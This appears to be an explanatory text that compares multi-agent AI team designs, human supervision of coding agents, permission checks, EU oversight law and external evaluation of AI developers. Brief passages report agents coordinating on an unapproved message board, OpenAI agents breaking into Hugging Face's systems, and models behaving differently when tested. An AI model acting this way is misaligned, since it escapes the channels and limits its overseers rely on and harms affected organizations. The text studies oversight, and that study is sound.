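Experimenters can run a team of AI agents on the same tasks under different arrangements, changing which agents may exchange messages and whether one of them is in charge. Researchers could not similarly weaken the French millers' court to see whether their bread got worse. The experiments with AI agents offer a test of the ranking's main prediction, that partners who depend more on one another need a stronger central authority.

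### Five ways to organize the work

Suppose an investor wants a report on a planned merger. It has to cover the regulators' position, the companies' official filings and the likely effect on their operations. A designer could organize the work in five ways:

- One agent does everything in turn and keeps all it has read in a single working memory.
- Three independent agents work without any contact, and a program puts their answers together without comparing them.
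- Three peers work separately at first, then read and criticize one another's findings for several rounds until they agree.
- An orchestrator, itself an AI agent, gives each of three other agents a part of the work, checks what they send back and writes the report.
- In a mixed team, an orchestrator directs the work, but the other agents can also consult one another.

Agents working as peers resemble a trust-based network, and an orchestrator resembles a leading firm. A single agent corresponds to a merger, because no information has to pass between separate decision-makers. None of the five designs has anything like a governing body, whose rules would also bind the orchestrator.

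### Where teams gained and lost

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these five designs using nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, so the revised study covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Every design had the same instructions and tools. The researchers also matched the reasoning budget, so the agents in a team had to share what a single agent had to itself.

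The table gives the percentage of tasks that each design solved on five of the benchmarks, averaged over the models.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent | Peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Software repairs | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

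Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read news about regulators while another reads official filings, and neither needs the other's results to begin. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to find a recipe, move the materials into place and then craft the object, in that order. A single agent did this in three steps. A team with an orchestrator had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on unnecessary messages.

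On the sixth benchmark, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands to a computer, independent agents did about as well as one agent (35 against 34 percent), while teams with an orchestrator solved only 28 percent. Across all six benchmarks, using a team instead of one agent made almost no difference on average. The small differences in the table deserve little weight, especially for software repairs. Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks per combination there, and the margin of error for a single combination was typically about 20 percentage points either way.

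### What an orchestrator catches

A common argument for an orchestrator is that it stops one agent's mistake from spreading. Kim and colleagues report that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, teams of peers 7.8 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. *SPD-RAG* (2026), which presents a system with one agent for each document, cites the first and last figures as the direct reason for its central coordinator.

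Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from logs of the agents' work, as a measure of the extra effort that coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63 percent of all tasks, a single agent failed 53 percent, and a team with an orchestrator failed 54 percent. On average, then, the orchestrator roughly made up for the damage done by splitting the work. The amplification measure also did not help to predict success once the researchers had taken other features into account.

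In the logs, agents failed to use a fact they had already established at a rate of 24.1 percent in independent teams, 11.2 percent among peers and 8.3 percent under an orchestrator. Misunderstandings between agents, such as conflicts over who had which task, occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent under an orchestrator, 3.2 percent among peers and 12.4 percent in mixed teams. Mixed teams had both a leader and open channels between members, and having to reconcile the two seems to have hurt them.

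Kim and colleagues also tested teams whose orchestrator was a stronger or weaker model than the agents it directed. In all three pairs they tested both ways, a weak orchestrator with strong agents did better than the reverse. With two Anthropic models, for example, the scores were 42 and 37 percent. The gaps are only two to five points on a single benchmark, so they are weak evidence, but they fit the earlier observation that a center can divide and check work without being the best at doing it.

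### Can the task tell a designer which team to use?

Kim and colleagues used their results to build a formula that predicts how well a design will do. Its inputs include the number of tools the agents have, the general ability of the model, how well a single agent does on the task, and how much team members communicate. They fitted the formula to most of the combinations and tested it on the rest, where it picked the best design 87 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random choice and 54 percent for a formula that considered only the model's ability.

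The combinations the researchers held back came from the same six benchmarks, so this is weaker support for matching form to need than it looks. A harder test used three models newer than those in the main study: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The formula predicted that a mixed team would be best for each of them on web research and would solve 56 percent of the tasks. Mixed teams solved between 39 and 44 percent, and the best design for each model was a team of peers or one with an orchestrator. The researchers tried these models on only this benchmark.

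The finding Kim and colleagues consider most reliable is that once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks, adding agents brings little benefit or makes performance worse. On the two benchmarks they added later, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark matched what this threshold predicts.

The statistical support is weaker than their summary suggests. When they allowed for the 260 combinations coming from only six benchmarks, the result that clearly held was that teams do better on tasks where a single agent also does better. The formula's term for whether extra agents help less as the single agent improves was no longer statistically significant. The office tasks are also an exception to the ceiling, since peers did slightly better than a single agent that already solved 63 percent of them.

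### What a team costs

The best-known favorable result comes from Anthropic, which sells such a system. Its *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, sends out several subagents at once and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the team scored 90.2 percent higher than Claude Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test of research questions. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

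The gain was expensive. Most of the cost of running a model depends on the number of tokens, the fragments of words it reads and writes. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team uses about 15 times as many, so a team costs nearly four times as much as a single agent.

Whether a team is worth its extra cost depends on the value of a right answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a single agent costs $2 per question and is right 40 percent of the time, while a team costs $7.50 and is right 76 percent of the time. The team costs $5.50 more and is right 36 percentage points more often, so it is worth using if a right answer is worth more than about $15. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison for each additional agent. Coase reasoned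 the same way about the size of a firm.

Anthropic says that teams of agents work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on a problem. In a separate test of web research, token use alone explained 80 percent of the differences in performance. A single agent with the same token budget might therefore have done as well.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five kinds of team equal reasoning budgets on questions whose answers require several linked facts. The single agent did at least as well as the best team at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for either to reason usefully.

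They explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that one agent writes for the next. Since the messages come from C alone, they cannot contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I stands for the information that one thing carries about another. A summary of a file may leave out the line that mattered, and it can't add a line that the file did not contain.

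The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it has read, but real models may overlook a fact in the middle of a long document. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up when the material is long or full of distractions, or when the team uses more computation. Their result is compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's system is meant for searches that turn up more material than a single agent can hold in memory.

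Computing probably doesn't explain everything, though. Kim and colleagues matched the reasoning budgets and still found large gains in financial analysis. They didn't equalize all computing use, since teams with an orchestrator achieved only about a third as many successes per token as a single agent.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

Most of the findings are about models from 2025 or earlier. Better models may need less help from a team, or they may work better in one, and studies from 2026 suggest that both happen.

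*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used the same kind of computer tasks on which Kim and colleagues had seen orchestrators fail. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy improved at each step from a single agent to larger teams. The largest improvement, from one agent to a small team, was 15.2 percent, but it fell to 3.0 percent when the researchers weighted the results by test. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, team size made almost no difference. Teams running the newer GPT-5.3-codex placed in the middle of the public ranking of systems that use that model, so teams were workable but had no obvious advantage. *Rethinking Scale* (2026) likewise found that, for small models, single agents offered the best balance of cost and results, while teams got stuck in failed handovers. Models seem to need a certain level of ability before teams improve their results.

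Adding agents eventually stops helping. In tests of building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Total token use kept growing as agents were added.

*OrchBench* (2026) tested how well recent models plan the work of a large team, using a simulation in place of real agents. GPT-5.5 led with 10 tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 with 50. In plans with up to 100 agents, Claude's score for passing information to the tasks that needed it fell from 98 percent with 500 tasks to 44 percent with 1,000. The company that made canned vegetables reached a similar limit with its thousands of farmers, but it could hand part of the work to producers' organizations. A designer might copy that solution by placing several smaller orchestrators under the main one, though this would add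 another layer of summaries.

### Dependence favored a single agent

The ranking predicts that as dependence grows, partners move from a loose network to a stronger center and eventually merge. In the experiments, the prediction about merging held up better than the one about a stronger center.

A single agent was clearly the best design when each step needed the result of the one before, as in Minecraft. Among the teams, the orchestrator scored 28 percent, below the peers at 33 and the mixed team at 35, which suggests that dependence between steps does not naturally call for a stronger center. The orchestrator had its best result in financial analysis, where the parts depended least on one another, and even there the peers were close behind.

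Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 programming jobs and varied how many of the jobs depended on others. In the set that was easiest to divide, 18 jobs were independent of one another, and in the hardest, 16 depended on others. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. In some runs the researchers assigned the jobs beforehand, and in others the agents chose their own jobs and discussed who would do what.

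A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, limits how much time a team can save. If a share p of the work can proceed in parallel, s agents can finish at most

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

times as fast as one agent. With five agents, that is about 3.6 times as fast when 90 percent of the work can proceed in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast when 20 percent can. The teams largely followed this pattern. On the most dependent jobs, teams with assigned work were on average 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens.

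Teams did better when their work was assigned in advance. The median team with assigned jobs was 1.36 times as fast as one agent, while the median self-organized team was only 0.88 times as fast. Self-organized agents overwrote each other's files and started jobs before the necessary parts existed. Their teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs. But the difference in speed between the two kinds of team was greatest on the jobs that were easiest to divide, the opposite of what the ranking would suggest.

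One likely reason is that merging has fewer drawbacks for software agents than for firms. The bed maker would weaken the workshop owner's incentives by buying the workshop, but a designer who replaces three agents with one has no owner's incentives to weaken. The firm had the highest constant in the invented cost lines from earlier, but the constant for a single AI agent may be close to the lowest, so a single agent can be the lowest-cost form over most of the range. The limit on its size is how much material it can use well at once, which is closer to Coase's point about the mistakes of an overburdened manager than to asset specificity.

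A large amount of material is therefore a better reason to use a team than dependence between its parts. If a job is too large for one agent but its parts depend heavily on one another, neither a single agent nor a team fits it well. An orchestrator may then be the least bad choice, although none of these experiments isolated that case.

A center also has disadvantages. Agents with assigned jobs waited longer for the slowest member, a median of 2.64 seconds per round against 1.42 in self-organized teams, where a faster agent could take over unfinished work. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) adds that fixed assignments cannot adapt when a job fails or a new dependency appears. Such failures and new dependencies are a form of consequential uncertainty, the ranking's other reason for a stronger center. Mieczkowski and colleagues specified all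 the dependencies beforehand, so their test does not cover this uncertainty. Their assigned plan was also closer to a detailed contract than to an orchestrator that can revise the plan.

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) comes closest to treating the strength of the center as adjustable. It varied the range of decisions the center left to the other agents. This had modest effects compared with the subject of the task, the course the work took and what the agents retained from earlier steps. As with the French poultry groups, the exact form may matter less than the ranking implies, as long as the designer avoids a bad mismatch.

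### Success is not the same as control

These experiments all scored speed, cost or correct answers, and none measured whether a person could notice that a team was going wrong and correct it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) argues that an orchestrator suits human supervision because it makes the plan and the flow of information explicit. This is plausible, since an orchestrator leaves a person fewer channels to follow, as the homebuilder did on his site, but it is an argument rather than a measured result. An orchestrator that condenses several reports into one also decides what the person sees.

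A single agent, the design that scored best on dependent tasks, may be harder to supervise than a team. Tran and Kiela point out that a team turns its intermediate steps into explicit messages, whereas a single agent keeps them within one line of reasoning. The messages lose information, but a supervisor can read them and stop the work between steps. A designer who chooses a single agent for its better score loses these checkpoints, unless the agent has to pause for approval of particular actions.

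A test of control could use the same tasks. Halfway through, the experimenter would change an instruction or plant an error in one agent's work. The score would depend on how many agents were still following the old instruction ten minutes later, how much work the team had to redo, and whether a person reading the logs could find where the error began. An orchestrator might do well if it passed the correction to everyone at once, or badly if it misread the correction and spread its own version. The design that finishes the most tasks could easily rank last on this test.

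The experiments also leave out conflicts of interest. All the agents work for the same user, and nobody gains if one cheats another. The experiments therefore test the need to coordinate, which Gulati and Singh distinguished from the fear that a partner will take what isn't its own. Much of the case for private courts and penalties rests on that fear, so experiments with cooperative agents cannot show whether a governing body is worthwhile.

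A designer also cannot assume that agents will use only the planned channels. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that he and investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that agents in a test had coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved.

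## One person supervising a coding agent

A coding agent reads and changes the files in a software project and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Some commands can delete data or send files to strangers and leave no trace in the finished code, so the programmer has to decide what the agent may do without asking. Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and most of the evidence on how one person and one AI system divide decisions comes from them.

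### Five roles for the person

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles a user can have. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user, and treats this as a choice separate from the agent's ability. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step.

| Role of the person | Who plans | Who does the work | What the person can still do |
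|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person | The person, with the agent's help on request | Everything |
| Collaborator | Both | Both, on separate tasks | Edit the plan, take over the agent's work |
| Consultant | The agent, after hearing the person's views | The agent | Pause the agent, ask for changes |
| Approver | The agent | The agent | Refuse certain actions, supply passwords |
| Observer | The agent | The agent | Read the log, switch the agent off |

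Suppose customers can't pay at the online shop from the earlier example. As an operator, an engineer looks for the fault herself and asks the agent for a few lines of code. As a collaborator, she repairs the payment page while the agent writes tests. As a consultant, she tells the agent which of two repairs she prefers. As an approver, she hears from it only when it needs a password or wants to change the live shop. As an observer, she finds out afterwards what it did.

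The person gains authority from the bottom of the table to the top, roughly as the center does in Ménard's ranking. An observer belongs at the trust-based end and an approver in the leader-led middle, as with the bookkeeper's payment agent, while an operator gives orders like the head of a company. The collaborator doesn't fit, because the levels measure which of two parties holds the decisions, while the ranking measures how many decisions the partners have handed to a center. She and the agent adjust to each other much as the rail-freight managers did, which would put them near the weak end of the ranking, yet she has more control than an approver.

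The five levels also contain nothing like a governing body. The closest thing is Feng and colleagues' proposal for autonomy certificates. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then add a little more human help each round until it completed enough of its tasks. This test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which may be less than the supervision it needs to be safe.

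*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. The levels are harder to use in conversation with programmers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried them as a survey question in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, but the people testing the draft found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

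### How much programmers let the agent do

The largest set of data comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

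Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. The reasons it lists for interruptions support this only in part. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. But 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. People who distrusted the agent from the start probably never reached 750 sessions, so some of the apparent growth in trust may come from their leaving.

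The agent also hands some decisions back to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of cases), and stopped to get approval for an action in only 11 percent. Anthropic trains the model to ask questions, but warns that it may not ask at the right moments.

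Claude sorted the sessions by complexity and reason, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the conversations by hand. The data also end in early 2026. Wu and colleagues independently surveyed 203 developers in August and September of that year, and their results are less reassuring than Anthropic's. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions more often without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review.

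Surprisingly, surveyed developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. The survey relied on volunteers' self-reports, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had answered too fast. The percentages therefore describe the remaining 203 respondents better than they describe developers in general.

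### What an approval is worth

A permission prompt protects a programmer only if she would refuse a dangerous request. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, cites an Anthropic figure that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

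A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is inattentive. If two commands in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8 percent. To learn whether reviewers notice dangerous commands, someone has to plant one and see whether they approve it.

Anthropic paid for such a test with 1,053 professional testers, who knew that the study was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the research firm replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The company also gave the commands to its automated check, a separate program that decides whether to let each action go ahead. The published totals give the following breakdown:

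| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and the check blocked 937, or 89 percent. If both had to agree before a command could run, they would have stopped 943, six more than the check alone. The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

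Anthropic published these figures while announcing that the check would replace prompts for most subscribers, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, and a programmer protecting her own project might be more careful. But the planted commands were obvious, and real ones often aren't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the file contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports the paper examined. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave them too little information to decide.

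Outside researchers have also found that people who check an agent's work may still miss problems. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they were about as confident on tasks where they caught few defects as on tasks where they caught many. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read a long list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

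*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked fewer actions beyond the agent's task than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the automated check is better than constant prompts but points out that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's test, the testers let through 86.4 percent, nearly eight times as many. The total number that get through matters more than the percentage, and it depends on how many commands programmers hand over. If programmers without prompts handed over eight times as many commands, and the share of dangerous ones stayed the same, about as many would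 get through as before. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the check complete about 25 percent more code changes. That is much less than an eightfold increase, but it counts finished work rather than commands.

All this makes the approver's role look weaker than the five levels suggest. Feng and colleagues worried about rubber-stamping at the approver level, and observed that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs none. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the programmer keeps formal authority while the agent gains real authority.

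### What European law asks of the supervisor

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text of the provision as of July 27, 2026, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The company that provides the system must enable the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

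- understand its abilities and limits and notice when something goes wrong,
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which the Act calls automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output,
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The list doesn't require a person to approve every action. The strictest rule on individual decisions covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

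An observer who has only an off switch would meet the last requirement but would struggle to meet the fourth, because she can't reverse an individual decision. An approver can refuse an action, but the experiments suggest that a button alone does little to reduce automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal side of this problem and describes responsibility for it as divided asymmetrically between the companies that provide a system and those that use it.

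The European Union's amendments of July 2026 postponed these duties. Article 14 now applies from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original dates as August 2026 and August 2027. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though providers and users of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

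Most coding agents will probably fall outside the article. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category and that the high-risk rules apply to an agent only if it is classed as high-risk. An agent that repairs an online shop seems not to be high-risk, while one that sorts job applications probably is. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in mid-2026.

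### Where authority goes as the work gets longer

The ranking predicts that long, unpredictable work needs a stronger center. If the person is the center, she should make more of the decisions herself as tasks get harder. Anthropic's data on customers' own agents show the opposite. People had some involvement in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and in 67 percent on the most complex. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and others that is partly consistent with Anthropic's data. The developers would accept more autonomy for demanding tasks, but less where they were responsible for the outcome.

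Within Claude Code, however, both the agent's questions and the users' interruptions became more common as tasks grew more complex. Looking at which decisions are involved helps reconcile the two findings. The agent most often asked which approach to take, and users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed but only 3 percent of its requests to perform an action. Programmers seem to keep decisions about what to build and leave those about individual commands to the agent. Sauvée's distinction between strategic and operational decisions in business networks fits this pattern better than a single level of autonomy for the whole task.

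The attention that approvals require explains much of the shift. Suppose a programmer needs 15 seconds to judge a command. A task with ten commands takes her two and a half minutes to review, and one with 600 takes two and a half hours, by which time she might as well have done the work herself. A participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) made the same complaint about checking every step. People in that study also disliked a single check at the end and wanted some checks along the way. The invented cost lines for firms assumed that a strong center has a high fixed cost but a low cost for each use. A person who approves commands one at a time needs almost no setup, but each further decision takes as much attention as the first.

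The agent doesn't take over all the commands, either. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions have sent each action to the automated check by default, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The check never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside, and a user who wants one has to run the command herself or leave this mode. An employer can also fix the mode for its whole staff. The check is the nearest thing to a governing body in a programmer's daily work, since its rules limit both her and the agent. Unlike the French millers, though, she had no part in writing the rules, which come from the company that sells the agent.

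So the prediction does better if the center can be something other than the person. But the switch to the check is weak evidence that programmers match supervision to their needs, since Anthropic chose the default and most people probably keep it. The ranking implies that the same person will supervise a risky task more closely than a safe one, but Wu and colleagues found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between the activities of any one developer. Some programmers do adjust their supervision to the risk. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they look harder when an action is risky or the task important, and less when time is short. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent work on his own code without asking for approval but reviews each action when the work touches other teams.

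Programmers' convenience is a poor guide to safety, especially in a long session, where the testers refused only one dangerous command in twenty. A safer division would save the person's attention for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, a task with 600 commands would produce about five prompts, few enough for her to read each one carefully. She could approve the plan at the start and test the result at the end.

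This depends on recognizing the five, which is difficult when a routine-looking file can contain a command to delete a database. Feng and colleagues list this difficulty among their open questions. A sandbox, an isolated copy of the system that holds no customer data, protects that data even if the programmer and the check both miss a harmful command. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability. Programmers may be willing to do that work. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers involved agents working within limits, showing what they are doing or letting people undo it.

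## Auditors, embedded evaluators and accords among AI developers

Programmers who rely on Claude Code's automated check also rely on Anthropic, which wrote the check's rules. Anthropic and its competitors have overseers too, and the ranking applies to these arrangements almost directly because the parties are separate organizations. The weakest arrangement of 2026 is an accord with no central authority. Outside evaluators, who can publish their findings but not give orders, come next. The strongest overseer is the European Commission, which can have a model taken off the market.

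### An accord without a center

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

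The signatories agreed that every company training and deploying frontier models, the most capable ones, should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking into other systems,
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work,
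- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same question,
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

They also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a clause that leaves open whether governments should later "codify these steps into laws or regulations".

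The accord sets no penalty for a signatory that ignores its promises. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms for the companies as "police yourselves". Nobody is assigned to decide whether a company has complied, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method.

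Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore hire a firm to assess controls that the firm had helped design. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter standards, but she is right about the gap.

A company that breaks its promises could still face consequences outside the accord. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the AI companies when they signed, and it might treat a broken public promise as deception under consumer law.

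The accord belongs below the diamond dealers in the ranking because it lacks their club's power to settle disputes and expel cheats. It is barely a hybrid by Ménard's definition, since the companies pool no assets and each still makes all its own decisions. They do share a reputation, as the farmers under one poultry label did, because an accident at one company may bring restrictions on all.

Sharing a reputation gives each company a reason to save on safety, as it gave the millers a reason to save on flour. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient auditor saves one company $50 million and raises the six companies' combined expected accident costs by $120 million. The company comes out ahead if it bears less than about 42 percent of that increase (50 ÷ 120), and an equal share would be only 17 percent.

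In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI that November, counting the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Lawsuits like this may do more than the accord to discipline a developer.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

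An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to the idea in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, gave reasons for embedding evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this work. But its main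 example supports the case, because the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose well before the final version of the model.

Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave the fullest access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

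Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators may do | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Investigate a limited question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Intermediate | See more information | Findings without approval, but Anthropic can redact details |
| Employee-like | Work much like Anthropic's own staff | Much the same as in the intermediate tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the narrow tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. METR is in the employee-like tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

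The developer chooses the evaluator in every tier, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence. Payment varies by evaluator. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no fee, although developers give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it doesn't need a developer's money.

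The consulting company Accenture is in a different position because Anthropic pays it directly and, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from other work for a developer. If it values future income as the diamond dealer did, that work is worth $45 million to it. A critical report with a one-in-five chance of ending the relationship would then cost it $9 million on average, however honest its staff are. METR has no such income to lose, but it could still lose its access.

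Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on one client, but it could still lose the joint business group.

### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work had begun before Anthropic promised embedded evaluators, so it does not test the new terms directly, but METR already had a right to publish that Anthropic could limit only by redaction.

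METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and that the public risk report understated how much research had accelerated.

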